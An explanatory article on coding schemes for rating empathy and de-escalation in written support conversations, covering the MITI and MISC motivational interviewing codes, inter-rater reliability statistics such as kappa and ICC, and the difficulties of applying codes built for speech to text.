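# Coding schemes for rating empathy and de-escalation in text transcripts

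## What does it mean to code a conversation for empathy or de-escalation?

A coding scheme is a set of written rules by which raters assign categories or scores to parts of a conversation. Psychotherapy researchers use these schemes to find out what counsellors do in a session. A rater marks each question, piece of advice and sign that the counsellor has understood the client in a recording or transcript. Researchers turn the marks into numbers, which they can compare between counsellors or with clients' later outcomes. They have rated empathy this way since at least the 1960s. Research on de-escalation, meaning conduct that lowers another person's anger, fear or agitation without force, is newer and comes mostly from psychiatric nursing.

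Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* that most of the older empathy scales were designed for long, face-to-face conversations, where the rater often has tone of voice to go on. Much support is now given in writing, on peer forums and crisis lines and sometimes by chatbots, and raters of those exchanges have only the words to judge.

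In an invented example, a user writes, "Third time I've asked. Nobody listens. I've stopped taking the tablets, what's the point." Reply A reads, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really frustrating. You should start them again and call your doctor." Reply B reads, "You've asked three times and still feel unheard, and the tablets have come to seem pointless. What was happening when you decided to stop?" Many readers would prefer one reply but struggle to explain their preference. A rater using a coding scheme has to give reasons that a second rater can check.

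### Raters and units

Raters may be clinicians, communication researchers, trained students, or crowdworkers hired online. Sharma and colleagues recruited eight freelancers and gave each one 30 minutes to an hour of training by phone and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts, which is a lot for crowdwork. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that crowdworkers on small paid tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. The study also used a newer kind of rater, the language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to apply a coding scheme to a transcript.

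Besides the rules, raters need a defined segment of conversation and some context for it. Sharma and colleagues showed their raters one post from a person seeking support and one response to it, and had them highlight the words that justified each score. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) recommends a random 20-minute segment of recorded speech. The scheme, known as the MITI, measures how well a counsellor practises motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a client's own reasons for changing. Coders must know beforehand which change the session is about so they can judge whether the counsellor is steering towards it.

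Raters need to read the user's message to judge whether a reply shows understanding of it, because "That sounds really frustrating" could follow thousands of different posts. This context is easy to supply, but computer models that predict empathy tend to disregard what the first speaker said, according to a finding by Lee and colleagues cited in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025).

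Then there is the question of what receives a code. The smallest unit is the utterance, one complete thought. Moyers and colleagues give the example "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?", which they split into two utterances with a code each. Reply A has at least two, the sympathy and the instruction. But is "I'm so sorry" one thought and "that sounds really frustrating" another? Raters who cut the text differently will end up with different totals before they have disagreed about the meaning of a single code. Moyers and colleagues therefore instruct coders to make fewer cuts when in doubt. They also allow only one question and one reflection for each uninterrupted stretch of counsellor speech, however many it contains. (A reflection is a statement that gives back what the other person said, or adds meaning or feeling not yet stated.)

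Some schemes code larger units, either a whole message or a whole conversation. In EPITOME, the framework Sharma and colleagues built for written peer support, each response gets a level from 0 to 2 on each of three kinds of empathic communication. Kumar and colleagues included a set of practice conversations with a median of 13 turns, and asked raters to what extent the supporter in each conversation had, for instance, validated the other person's emotions.

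Coding small units, such as single utterances, shows where something happened, which is useful for training a helper, but it loses the sequence. If a helper asks a good question and then ignores the answer, a rater who scores each reply on its own will miss the failure.

### Counts and global ratings

A behaviour count records how often a defined act occurs, while a global rating is one score for a whole conversation or segment, based on overall judgement. The MITI uses both. For counts, Moyers and colleagues say coders should apply the category definitions and avoid inference wherever possible. For global ratings, coders start from 3 on a five-point scale and move up or down based on their overall impression, which the manual explicitly does not expect them to break into parts. Stopping too often can disrupt that impression, so a novice may go through the recording once for the global ratings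 and again for the counts.

Counts and global ratings each have weaknesses that the other partly covers. Counts don't measure quality, so ten reflections that miss the client's point add as much to the total as ten that catch it. Counts also rise with the length of the conversation, so researchers often use ratios, such as reflections per question, to compare short chats with long ones. A global rating can take quality and timing into account, but a score of 2 doesn't show the helper what to do differently, and two raters may give it for unrelated reasons. Raters also need enough material to form an impression. Moyers and colleagues urge caution with segments much shorter or longer than 20 minutes, and each reply in the invented exchange is only two sentences long.

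### Why transcripts show only expressed empathy

"Empathy" can refer to something in the helper, in the words or in the person helped. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, treats these as three phases of one process. First the listener takes in the other person's experience and resonates with it, then the listener shows this, in words or otherwise, and finally the other person becomes aware that someone has understood. The process can fail at any phase. For example, a therapist may understand perfectly but keep quiet because the client is rushing on, or the therapist may speak and the client may take the words to mean something else.

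From a transcript, raters can score only the middle phase, expressed empathy, which is the understanding or concern that a reader can see in a person's words, as distinct from what that person feels. Barrett-Lennard does not count it as second-phase empathy when a listener reflects back the other person's words with a manner of concern but no inner resonance, but a rater cannot tell whether that resonance is present. Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models, studying empathic communication rather than empathy as a personal trait. Coders can therefore rate a chatbot's reply without first settling whether the chatbot feels anything.

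The more important loss is how the recipient experienced the conversation. Barrett-Lennard reviews studies from the 1970s in which judges rated therapists' empathy and clients rated how well they felt understood. The two ratings usually correlated only weakly, and sometimes not at all. Sharma and colleagues concede that expressed empathy may differ from what the support seeker perceives, but they measure it anyway because asking people in distress for ratings carries ethical risks and psychotherapy research finds a strong correlation between expressed empathy and good outcomes. Both reasons are fair, but a correlation across many clients is weak evidence of whether a particular client felt heard in a particular conversation.

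Some researchers have tried to approximate the recipient's view. In one framework that Kumar and colleagues tested, raters estimate how far a response would make the other person feel understood. *EMPA* (2026) goes further in a small pilot by having annotators study a card describing a persona's concerns and state of mind, then judge each turn in the first person, as that persona. This may well catch replies that look correct but that the recipient would take badly, though the rating is still a guess. Recipients' own reports are not conclusive either. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which used a language model to code the replies of exercise-coaching chatbots, concludes that users may struggle to tell levels of empathy apart and yet benefit from more of it.

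### De-escalation as conduct or as result

"De-escalation" can mean trying to calm someone or succeeding at it. A nurse who speaks calmly to a furious patient is de-escalating in the first sense even if the patient throws a chair, but not in the second. *De-escalation of aggressive behaviour in healthcare settings* (Hallett and Dickens, 2017) reviews 79 papers and defines the term in the first sense, as a set of things staff do with the aim of reducing aggression: communication, self-regulation, assessment, actions, and keeping people safe. It lists the consequences separately.

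A scheme can rate a person's conduct or its result. The English modified De-escalating Aggressive Behaviour Scale (EMDABS), from *Effective ingredients of verbal de‐escalation* (Mavandadi, Bieling and Madsen, 2016), rates conduct. Each of its seven items describes best, acceptable and least desirable staff practice. To rate the result, a rater would read what the other person wrote afterwards and decide whether they had calmed down.

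The outcome of a conversation matters most, but it is hard to judge from a transcript. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported for their own texts with the labels that outside readers gave, and found that both human and machine labels differed significantly from the writers' reports. Shorter messages and fewer exclamation marks might mean that the person is calm, or equally that they have given up. If they stop replying, there is no evidence either way.

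Even a clear change of mood may have a cause other than what the helper said. Hallett and Dickens describe research on psychiatric wards in which verbal aggression, de-escalation and as-needed medication occurred in every possible order, so it is difficult to tell whether talking calmed the patients. The invented exchange ends with the helper's reply, so it has no outcome to rate.

Rating conduct avoids these difficulties, but nobody has established which conduct works. Hallett and Dickens found no demonstration of which components of de-escalation are most effective, and they cite an older model in which Turnbull and colleagues warn that what calms one person may inflame another. Someone who has already asked three times might take the question at the end of Reply B as interest or as one more delay. A high score for conduct therefore means that the helper did what experts recommend, but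 separate evidence is needed to show that this calmed the person.

### How researchers measure agreement

A score that depends on who gave it reflects the rater more than the conversation, so researchers check inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent raters give the same scores to the same material. Often one coder rates everything and a second repeats a portion, which was at least 20% in *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*. The coders in that study also repeated some of their own work two weeks later, because people's use of a code drifts. These checks don't show that a code measures the right thing, since two raters could agree perfectly on the number of question marks in a conversation without measuring empathy.

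Percentage agreement is the simplest statistic, the share of items to which both raters gave the same code. It flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the other, since two people who mostly write "no" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each code. Kappa is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

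Suppose two raters read 100 replies and mark whether each contains a certain kind of statement. Two different codes might give these results:

| | Code marked in 15% of replies | Code marked in 7% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters "yes" | 10 | 2 |
| Both raters "no" | 80 | 88 |
| Raters disagree | 5 each way | 5 each way |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 74.5% | 87.0% |
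| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.23 |

For the first code, each rater says "yes" 15 times, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 for "yes" plus 0.85 × 0.85 for "no", or 0.745. Kappa is then 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. For the second code, the same steps give 0.030 / 0.130, or about 0.23.

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. That suits categories but is harsh for graded scales, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. With the quadratic weights that Kumar and colleagues used, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so on a five-point scale the penalty for a one-point difference is a sixteenth of that for a four-point difference.

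For numerical scores, such as totals over several items, researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations rather than differences between raters. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality* gives one version as (MSR − MSE) / MSR. MSR reflects how much the cases' average scores differ, and MSE reflects the variation left after accounting for those differences and for each rater's general strictness.

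An ICC that allows for one rater being consistently stricter can mislead. If one rater gives four conversations 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they never agree, yet this ICC is a perfect 1. That is fine for ranking helpers, but with a pass mark of 3, the first rater passes three of the four conversations and the second passes two. The ICC for absolute agreement is lower when one rater is stricter, so readers need to know which version a study reports.

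Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and any type of scale, even when raters skipped some items. For the two codes in the table, alpha is about 0.61 and 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

### Rare codes

Whether a kappa counts as good depends partly on whose scale one uses. A kappa of 0.61 is "substantial" agreement on the widely used Landis and Koch scale, which *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* sets out, but only "moderate" under the stricter guidelines used in the human-animal interaction study. Kumar and colleagues call such labels inherently arbitrary and compare other raters with the level of agreement that experts reach among themselves.

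Statisticians know the drop from 0.61 to 0.23 at the same percentage agreement as the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat it as a bias in kappa and propose using Gwet's AC1 instead, which is 0.87 and 0.89 for the two codes in the table. A common correction for prevalence gives 0.80 for both. These figures fairly reflect how often the raters match, but they don't show how rarely the raters agree that the rarer code is present. At least one rater marked it in 12 replies, and both marked it in only 2. Someone who wrote "no" for all 100 replies without reading them would match either rater on 93, more than the 90 on which the raters matched each other, but would get a kappa of zero, which seems right.

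Low kappas on rare codes are also unstable. If the second rater in the table had said "yes" to one more of the replies that the first rater marked, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.35.

This comes up often in coding for empathy because some categories are rare. Sharma and colleagues labelled 7,062 exchanges from the peer-support platform TalkLife, and only 178 of the responses, about 2.5%, were coded as "weak" interpretation, their term for a bare mention of understanding such as "I understand how you feel". A reliability check on 100 replies would include only two or three. A study of a rare code should therefore report the raw counts and give agreement on "yes" and "no" separately, as *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) suggests. For the rarer code in the table, agreement is about 95% on "no" and about 29% on "yes". Researchers can also select replies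 for the check so that the rare code appears more often, but the resulting kappa no longer applies to ordinary conversations.

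## How do the motivational interviewing codes work?

Motivational interviewing is meant for people who have mixed feelings about changing a behaviour, such as smoking or drinking. The behaviour that a session is about is called the change goal. Practitioners call a client's statements in favour of changing "change talk" ("I'd have more energy for the kids") and statements in favour of carrying on as before "sustain talk" ("It's the only thing that calms me down").

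Jelsma, Mertens and colleagues (2015) report in *How to Measure Motivational Interviewing Fidelity in Randomized Controlled Trials* that reviews have found motivational interviewing better than no treatment and about as good as other evidence-based treatments. They also complain that many trials never checked whether the counsellors were practising it, so readers can't tell what produced the results. The usual tool for that check is the MITI, which measures fidelity, or how closely a helper's conduct matches the method they are meant to be using.

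Moyers and colleagues limit the MITI to sessions whose change goal is a behaviour, such as taking medication. "Becoming a better person" doesn't qualify, because coders can't agree on which statements favour it. The scheme also fits badly when the counsellor doesn't want to steer the client either way, although researchers can still use some of the ratings and counts to judge basic counselling skills. Much written peer support has no change goal, so only those ratings and counts would suit it.

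### The segment and the four global ratings

When Moyers and colleagues tried segments longer than the usual 20 minutes, coders became less attentive, found it harder to form an overall judgement, and struggled to find uninterrupted time. For sessions of two to five minutes, the manual advises skipping the global ratings and coding only the behaviour counts.

The segment should be chosen at random because a counsellor's skill can vary within a session. Jelsma and colleagues describe a study that required counsellors to agree a plan for change with the client before the session ended. When clients weren't ready, counsellors who had started well became directive. A coder who heard only the last 20 minutes would have scored them much lower than one who heard the first 20.

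Coders then give four global ratings. The first two make up the technical side of the method and the other two the relational side:

- **Cultivating Change Talk:** how actively the counsellor encourages the client to talk in favour of the change.
- **Softening Sustain Talk:** how far the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons against it.
- **Partnership:** how far the counsellor shares power and treats the client as the expert on their own life.
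- **Empathy:** how far the counsellor grasps the client's perspective, or tries to, and conveys that understanding.

A counsellor who reflects a client's reasons for not changing may score higher on Empathy but lower on Softening Sustain Talk. Moyers and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and tell coders to judge the session as a whole, since early sympathetic listening may make later progress possible. They also accept that some high ratings may be undeserved. If a client never offers sustain talk, coders can't know whether the counsellor skilfully avoided it or the client had none, so they give the counsellor the benefit of the doubt and may assign a high rating.

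The Empathy scale has a description, or anchor, for each score:

| Score | Anchor | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no attention to the client's perspective | Asks only for facts |
| 2 | Sporadic efforts to explore it, perhaps with inaccurate understanding | Reflections often misread the client |
| 3 | Active efforts to understand, with modest success | Some accurate reflections, but may miss the point |
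| 4 | Repeated efforts and accurate understanding, mostly of what the client has said outright | Accurately reflects what the client has already said |
| 5 | Deep understanding, including of what the client means but has not said | Many accurate complex reflections |

Moyers and colleagues tell coders to keep empathy separate from sympathy, warmth, acceptance, genuineness, support and advocacy for the client, which makes their definition narrower than the everyday one. A counsellor who is kind for 20 minutes but never finds out what the client thinks could get a 1, while a rather cool counsellor who keeps working out what the client means could get a 5.

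### Volleys, utterances and the ten behaviour codes

For the counts, coders first divide the counsellor's speech into volleys. A volley is everything the counsellor says before the client next speaks, and listening noises from the client, such as "yeah" or "right", don't end it. Coders then split each volley into utterances and give each utterance at most one code.

Each volley can receive each code only once, so it can have at most one question code and one reflection code. If any reflection in the volley is complex, the reflection code is "complex" rather than "simple". A volley can also receive only one of the two persuasion codes, which limits it to eight codes in total. In written exchanges, a long message still counts as one volley, so the same limit applies.

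Here are the ten codes, with invented examples based on the user who has stopped taking their tablets:

| Code | What the coder marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Information | Neutral facts, feedback or professional opinion | "Nausea is a common side effect." |
| Persuade | An open attempt to change the client's mind or conduct, or advice that doesn't acknowledge their choice | "You need to be on these tablets." |
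| Persuade with Permission | The same, but after the client asks for it or agrees to it, or with words that leave the choice open | "Since you ask, I'd go back on them." |
| Question | Any question, open or closed | "When did you last take one?" |
| Simple Reflection | Gives back what the client said and adds little | "You've stopped taking them." |
| Complex Reflection | Adds substantial meaning or emphasis | "Being ignored has made you doubt the whole treatment." |
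| Affirm | Names a specific strength, effort or good quality | "You kept asking when it would have been easier to give up." |
| Seeking Collaboration | Shares power or seeks agreement on what to do | "Would it be all right if we talked about the tablets?" |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | Makes clear that the decision is the client's | "Whether you take them is up to you." |
| Confront | Argues, corrects, blames, shames or warns | "You stopped your tablets and you're surprised you feel bad?" |

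Affirm, Seeking Collaboration and Emphasizing Autonomy count as "MI-adherent", and Persuade and Confront as "non-adherent". The rest count as neither.

Coders leave much of what a counsellor says uncoded, including greetings, remarks about how the session will run, and talk about the weather. They also don't code general praise ("You did great!") or expressions of support ("I know it's really hard to stop smoking"), and they usually code specific praise only the first two or three times.

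Most of the remaining rules tell coders what to do when they are unsure, and nearly all of them favour the less impressive code. Coders mark a reflection as simple if it might be simple or complex, and a statement as a reflection if it might be a reflection or an affirmation. Among the three adherent codes, they assign Emphasizing Autonomy least readily and Affirm most readily, because Moyers and colleagues consider affirmations easy to give. Coders are also lenient about possible mistakes, so they code possible persuasion as Giving Information and give no code to a statement that could be either a confrontation or a reflection. The counts therefore tend to understate both skill and mistakes in borderline cases.

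Some coding decisions depend on hearing the counsellor. Moyers and colleagues describe some examples as "probably" confrontations and tell coders to listen for tone. For the same reason, Jelsma and colleagues advise against assessing fidelity from transcripts alone.

A counsellor can also follow the wording of a code but not its intent, for instance by asking "Is it OK if I share something?" before every piece of advice. Under the manual, the coder would still mark Persuade with Permission but would lower the Partnership rating, so the global ratings act as a check on the counts.

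### Coding the two replies

To apply the MITI to the exchange from the previous section, we assume the change goal is for the user to start taking the tablets again.

In Reply A, the apology is sympathy and gets no code. "That sounds really frustrating" could count as a simple reflection because it names a feeling the user has almost stated, but a strict coder might treat it as support, which isn't coded. The instruction to restart the tablets and call a doctor is clearly Persuade, because it gives advice the user didn't ask for and doesn't acknowledge that they may decline it.

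Reply B contains one reflection ("You've asked three times and still feel unheard, and the tablets have come to seem pointless") and one question, about what was happening when the user decided to stop. The reflection is harder to classify as simple or complex. Most of it repeats the user's words, but it adds the assumption that the user's closing "what's the point" referred to the tablets, which the user didn't say. If the coder can't decide, the rule is to code it as simple.

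| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Reflection | 1 | 1 |
| Question | 0 | 1 |
| Persuade | 1 | 0 |
| All other codes | 0 | 0 |

Reply B scores better on the counts, but only because Reply A contains an instruction. Both replies get the same credit for reflecting, although Reply B shows much more understanding of the message. The Empathy rating should measure this difference, but two sentences are far too little to rate. If a counsellor responded like Reply B for a whole session, the closest anchor would probably be 4, which describes accurate understanding of what the client has said explicitly.

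The MITI's Question code also doesn't record what a question is about. The user in this exchange might have meant that life has no point, but a reply that asked about suicide would get the same code as one that asked what time it was. Reply B's question may also lower its score on another scale, because asking why someone stopped invites them to list reasons for not starting again, which is sustain talk.

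### Summary scores and thresholds

Moyers and colleagues recommend combining the codes into summary scores, some of which have thresholds for "fair" and "good" practice. Suppose a coder rates a counsellor 4 for Partnership, 4 for Empathy, 3 for Cultivating Change Talk and 4 for Softening Sustain Talk. The coder also counts 12 simple reflections, 8 complex reflections, 16 questions, 2 affirmations, 3 instances of Seeking Collaboration, 1 of Emphasizing Autonomy, 3 of Persuade and 1 of Confront.

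| Summary score | Formula | Fair | Good | Invented counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 |
| Technical | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 | (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5 |
| Share of complex reflections | Complex / (simple + complex) | 40% | 50% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | All reflections / all questions | 1:1 | 2:1 | 20 / 16 = 1.25:1 |
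| Total MI-adherent | Seeking Collaboration + Affirm + Emphasizing Autonomy | None set | None set | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Total non-adherent | Confront + Persuade | None set | None set | 1 + 3 = 4 |

This counsellor is good on the relational score and fair on the other three measures that have thresholds, but small differences in coding could change these ratings. If a second coder judged two of the simple reflections to be complex, the share of complex reflections would rise to 50% and count as good. If the second coder gave Empathy a 3, the relational score would fall to 3.5 and count as only fair.

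Scores from short exchanges are even less reliable. Reply A has one reflection and no questions, so its reflection-to-question ratio is undefined. Reply B's share of complex reflections is either 0% or 100%, depending on one borderline coding decision.

Moyers and colleagues say the thresholds come from expert opinion and lack supporting data. Elsewhere in the 2015 manual, they say there is enough evidence to keep the two reflection thresholds from earlier versions, but they don't say what it is. They set no thresholds for adherent and non-adherent totals because they had no data to base them on. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of motivational interviewing for vets, still describes 4.2.1 as the latest version of the MITI and says its thresholds come from expert consensus.

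### What the longer code adds

The MITI is a shortened version of the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, or MISC. In *Assessing the Integrity of Motivational Interviewing Interventions*, Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2003) tested a version of the MISC that required three passes through each recording. On the first pass, coders gave 12 global ratings, six for the therapist, four for the client and two for their interaction. On the second, they gave every utterance one of 27 therapist codes or one of four client codes. On the third, they measured how much of the time each person talked.

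The MISC distinguishes between therapist behaviours that the MITI groups together. It has eight codes for reflections where the MITI has two, because coders must decide whether the therapist repeated, rephrased, paraphrased or summarised what the client said, and whether the reflection was about a feeling. It also has separate codes for warnings, self-disclosure and support.

More importantly, the MISC codes the client's speech, so a coder can count how often the client spoke for or against the change. A MITI coder can judge only whether the therapist encouraged such talk. Neither scheme's totals show the order of what was said, so they can't show how a therapist responded when a client resisted.

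*Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* describes the MISC as labour-intensive and expensive, and gives this as the reason for developing something simpler. CASAA, the University of New Mexico research centre that publishes both codes, explains in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* that a code short enough for one pass has no room for client change talk. That omission is reasonable for a trial that only needs to check whether counsellors followed the method. Anyone who wants to know whether the conversation moved the client towards change would need the MISC or something like it.

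### How far raters agree on spoken sessions

Most studies of these codes label an ICC below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

In the 2003 study of the MISC, two graduate students coded 86 recordings of counselling sessions for people trying to stop smoking. The students trained for 40 hours over four weeks, and both coded 50 of the recordings. According to the abstract, 75% of the global ratings but only 44% of the behaviour counts had good to excellent reliability.

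Those percentages need correcting. The discussion section describes the same figures as the share with fair, good or excellent reliability, and the study's tables support that wording for the global ratings. Nine of the 12 global ratings (75%) were fair or better, and seven (58%) were good or better. Of the 30 counts with a reported ICC, 17 (57%) were fair or better and 11 (37%) were good or better, so neither share matches the 44% figure. Still, a larger share of the global ratings than of the counts had good or better reliability.

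Coders agreed well on Empathy, with an ICC of 0.77. Confront had an ICC of zero because whenever one coder marked a confrontation in a recording, the other did not. Coders also had trouble deciding whether a reflection was about a feeling. For paraphrases, the ICC was 0.69 for those without feeling and 0.31 for those with it, but it rose to 0.78 when the researchers merged the two, so the coders could recognise a paraphrase. Their disagreement about feeling is a problem for anyone who wants to use these counts to measure empathy.

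Noble, Godfrey and colleagues (2018), in *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention assessed from recordings*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Two raters used an older version of the MITI, with five global ratings and seven counts, on 22 consultations between health advisers and people trying to lose weight. These are their ICCs:

| Global ratings | ICC | Behaviour counts | ICC |
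|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (keeping to the topic) | 0.83 | Giving Information | 0.86 |
| Empathy | 0.53 | Simple Reflections | 0.83 |
| Collaboration | 0.37 | MI-adherent | 0.81 |
| Evocation (drawing out the client's reasons) | 0.34 | Closed Questions | 0.65 |
| Autonomy/Support | Not reliable enough to report | Complex Reflections | 0.63 |
| | | Open Questions | 0.53 |
| | | Non-adherent | 0.37 |

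With only 22 consultations, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Empathy runs from −0.14 to 0.80, a range from no agreement to excellent agreement. The advisers' scores didn't differ significantly between clients who had lost at least 5% of their weight and those who hadn't, but with 11 people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

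A test of the current version gave better results for both kinds of score. Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016), in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)*, trained four undergraduates to code 50 recordings of real treatment sessions. Reliability was good to excellent for everything except Emphasizing Autonomy and the share of complex reflections. The second exception matters more because that share is one of the four scores with a threshold.

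Agreement between coders varied widely in other trials. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, coders agreed so little on all five global ratings that the researchers dropped the ratings and relied on the counts. Coders in *Is a motivational interviewing based lifestyle intervention for obese pregnant women* agreed well on most of the same ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for Evocation and 0.75 for Collaboration, but only 0.52 for Autonomy/Support.

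Rater agreement on empathy also varies between studies. *Rate My Therapist*, a study of automatic coding, reports an ICC of 0.60 for human ratings with an earlier version of the MITI, and a kappa of 0.74 when the researchers reduced those ratings to high or low. The highest figures come from a separate instrument, the Therapist Empathy Scale, on which observers score nine items for a session. *Development of the Therapist Empathy Scale* (Decker, Nich and colleagues, 2014) reports ICCs of 0.87 to 0.91 across 315 sessions.

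### Why the studies disagree

These studies don't show whether counts or global ratings are more reliable, because they don't compare the same things. One difference is how they calculate the ICC. Noble and colleagues report the reliability of the average of two raters' scores, which is always higher than that of a single rater when the raters agree at all. The 2003 figures are for a single rater. Dividing an ICC for the average of two raters by two minus that ICC gives the ICC for a single rater. For Empathy in the weight-loss trial, this gives 0.53 / 1.47, or 0.36, against 0.77 in the 2003 study, a wider gap than in the published figures.

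The weight-loss figures also don't reflect consistent differences in strictness between raters. One rater counted an average of 12.3 instances of Giving Information per consultation and the other counted 9.1, yet the ICC was 0.86. For non-adherent behaviour, the averages were 8.2 and 4.8. If a service set a limit on non-adherent behaviour, the result would depend heavily on which rater did the coding.

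The ICC also depends on how much the sessions differ, because it measures the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between them. It therefore falls when the counsellors perform more alike, even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose a rater's errors have a standard deviation of half a point on the five-point scale, a variance of 0.25. If the sessions' true ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If their standard deviation is only half a point, the ICC is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50.

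Global ratings tend to cluster because the scale has only five points and raters start from the middle. In *Attitudes and experiences towards the application of motivational interviewing by podiatrists*, all four podiatrists without training in the method scored 3 on Softening Sustain Talk. Because their scores did not vary, an ICC for that group would be meaningless.

The weight-loss trial fits this explanation fairly well. Direction had the widest spread of the global ratings and the highest ICC, while each rater's Empathy scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 or 0.7. In the study of pregnant women, the coaches' average Evocation scores ranged from 1.7 to 4.4, and coders agreed much better on that scale than the weight-loss raters did. But spread doesn't fully explain agreement, which was still mediocre on Autonomy/Support even though the same coaches ranged from 2.3 to 4.3.

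Counts can vary more, but only if the behaviour is common. In the 2003 study, more frequent codes tended to be more reliable (a correlation of 0.39). The MISC splits behaviour into so many categories that some rarely occurred, particularly since the four counsellors had similar training and followed the same session outline. The MITI used in the weight-loss trial had only seven counts, two of which pooled several behaviours. When the 2003 researchers pooled the behaviours consistent with motivational interviewing, they got an ICC of 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of counts in the later trial may therefore come from its fewer, broader categories.

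Training may explain some of the rest. The 2003 coders learned from the study's first author, who also helped develop the MITI. The weight-loss raters practised on 18 consultations and met regularly to discuss discrepancies. Jelsma and colleagues say MITI coders need more than 40 hours of training. None of these studies varied the training while keeping the sessions the same, so they don't show how much difference it made.

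In both studies, raters had trouble agreeing on conduct that goes against the method. Pooled non-adherent behaviour had the lowest ICC of any count in the weight-loss trial, and its nearest equivalent was the least reliable of the five pooled measures in the 2003 study, at 0.51. Jelsma and colleagues suggest that avoiding this conduct, along with showing empathy, may be among the better predictors of whether clients change, which would mean that raters have most difficulty with one of the most important things the MITI measures.

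## What changes when a code made for speech is applied to writing?

Coders who work from a transcript can't hear the counsellor's voice, one of the cues they use to recognise conduct that goes against motivational interviewing. A MITI coder can mark a question, or even a reflection, as Confront if the counsellor's voice makes it confrontational. Moyers and colleagues give the example "You were taking Antabuse but you drank anyway?" (Antabuse makes people ill if they drink alcohol.) In a curious voice, the same words could be a sincere request for an explanation.

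MITI coders lose voice and timing when they work from text, but they never used body language, which *Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support* (Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2024) lists with tone and irony among the cues missing from text-based support. Moyers and colleagues gathered most of their early data from audio recordings, and they tell coders who have video not to alter the scheme to include visual information.

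### Tone, pauses and interruptions

Tone affects other scores besides Confront. Coders credit an affirmation only if it seems genuine, and they may lower the Partnership rating if the counsellor asks permission in a perfunctory way. With only text, they would probably have more trouble telling a confrontation from a reflection. Because they don't code doubtful cases, they would leave more hostile remarks uncoded, and some helpers would score better on a transcript than on a recording.

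Punctuation partly makes up for this. A question mark, like a rising voice, can show that "You've stopped taking them?" is a question rather than a reflection, although many people leave question marks out when they chat. Emoji are harder to interpret, since a winking face after the Antabuse question might soften it or make it crueller.

If a counsellor repeats something the client said only to set up a question, the coder doesn't count it as a reflection. For it to count, the counsellor has to pause and let the client respond before asking the question. A single written message has no such pause. In Reply B from the earlier exchange, the question immediately follows the reflection. Most coders would probably still count the reflection because it does more than name the topic, but they would have no pause to guide them. If the helper had sent the two sentences as separate messages five seconds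 apart, it would be hard to say whether the user had a chance to respond.

Asking for permission raises a similar problem. The manual treats it as a fault when a counsellor asks to give advice and then gives it without waiting for an answer. An answer by email could take a day, so a considerate helper might well put the request and the advice in one message.

In writing, nobody can interrupt a half-typed message, but messages can cross. A user may answer one question while the helper is typing the next, and the helper then seems to ignore an answer they hadn't seen. Coders need timestamps to judge this fairly.

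### From volleys to messages

A written volley can be one message or several in a row, of any length, but under the MITI it receives at most one reflection code and one question code. The table shows the codes for one long reply from a helper that contains four reflections, one of them complex, and two questions. It also shows the codes for the same sentences sent as four short messages, each with one reflection, when the user answers after each.

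| How the coder counts | Reflections | Questions | Reflection-to-question ratio | Share of complex reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long message, MITI rule | 1 | 1 | 1:1 (fair) | 100% (good) |
| One long message, every utterance counted | 4 | 2 | 2:1 (good) | 25% (below fair) |
| Four short messages, MITI rule | 4 | 2 | 2:1 (good) | 25% (below fair) |

Counting every utterance doubles the ratio but cuts the share of complex reflections by three quarters, so neither method consistently gives higher scores. Under the MITI rule, the same sentences also get different scores depending on how often the user replies. That may not matter much in speech, where the client can easily respond between points, but written replies often make several points at once.

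The volley rule can also hide poor practice. A message with one reflection and five questions scores 1:1 under the rule, but 1:5 if each utterance is counted. A helper who put at least one reflection and one question in every message would always score 1:1.

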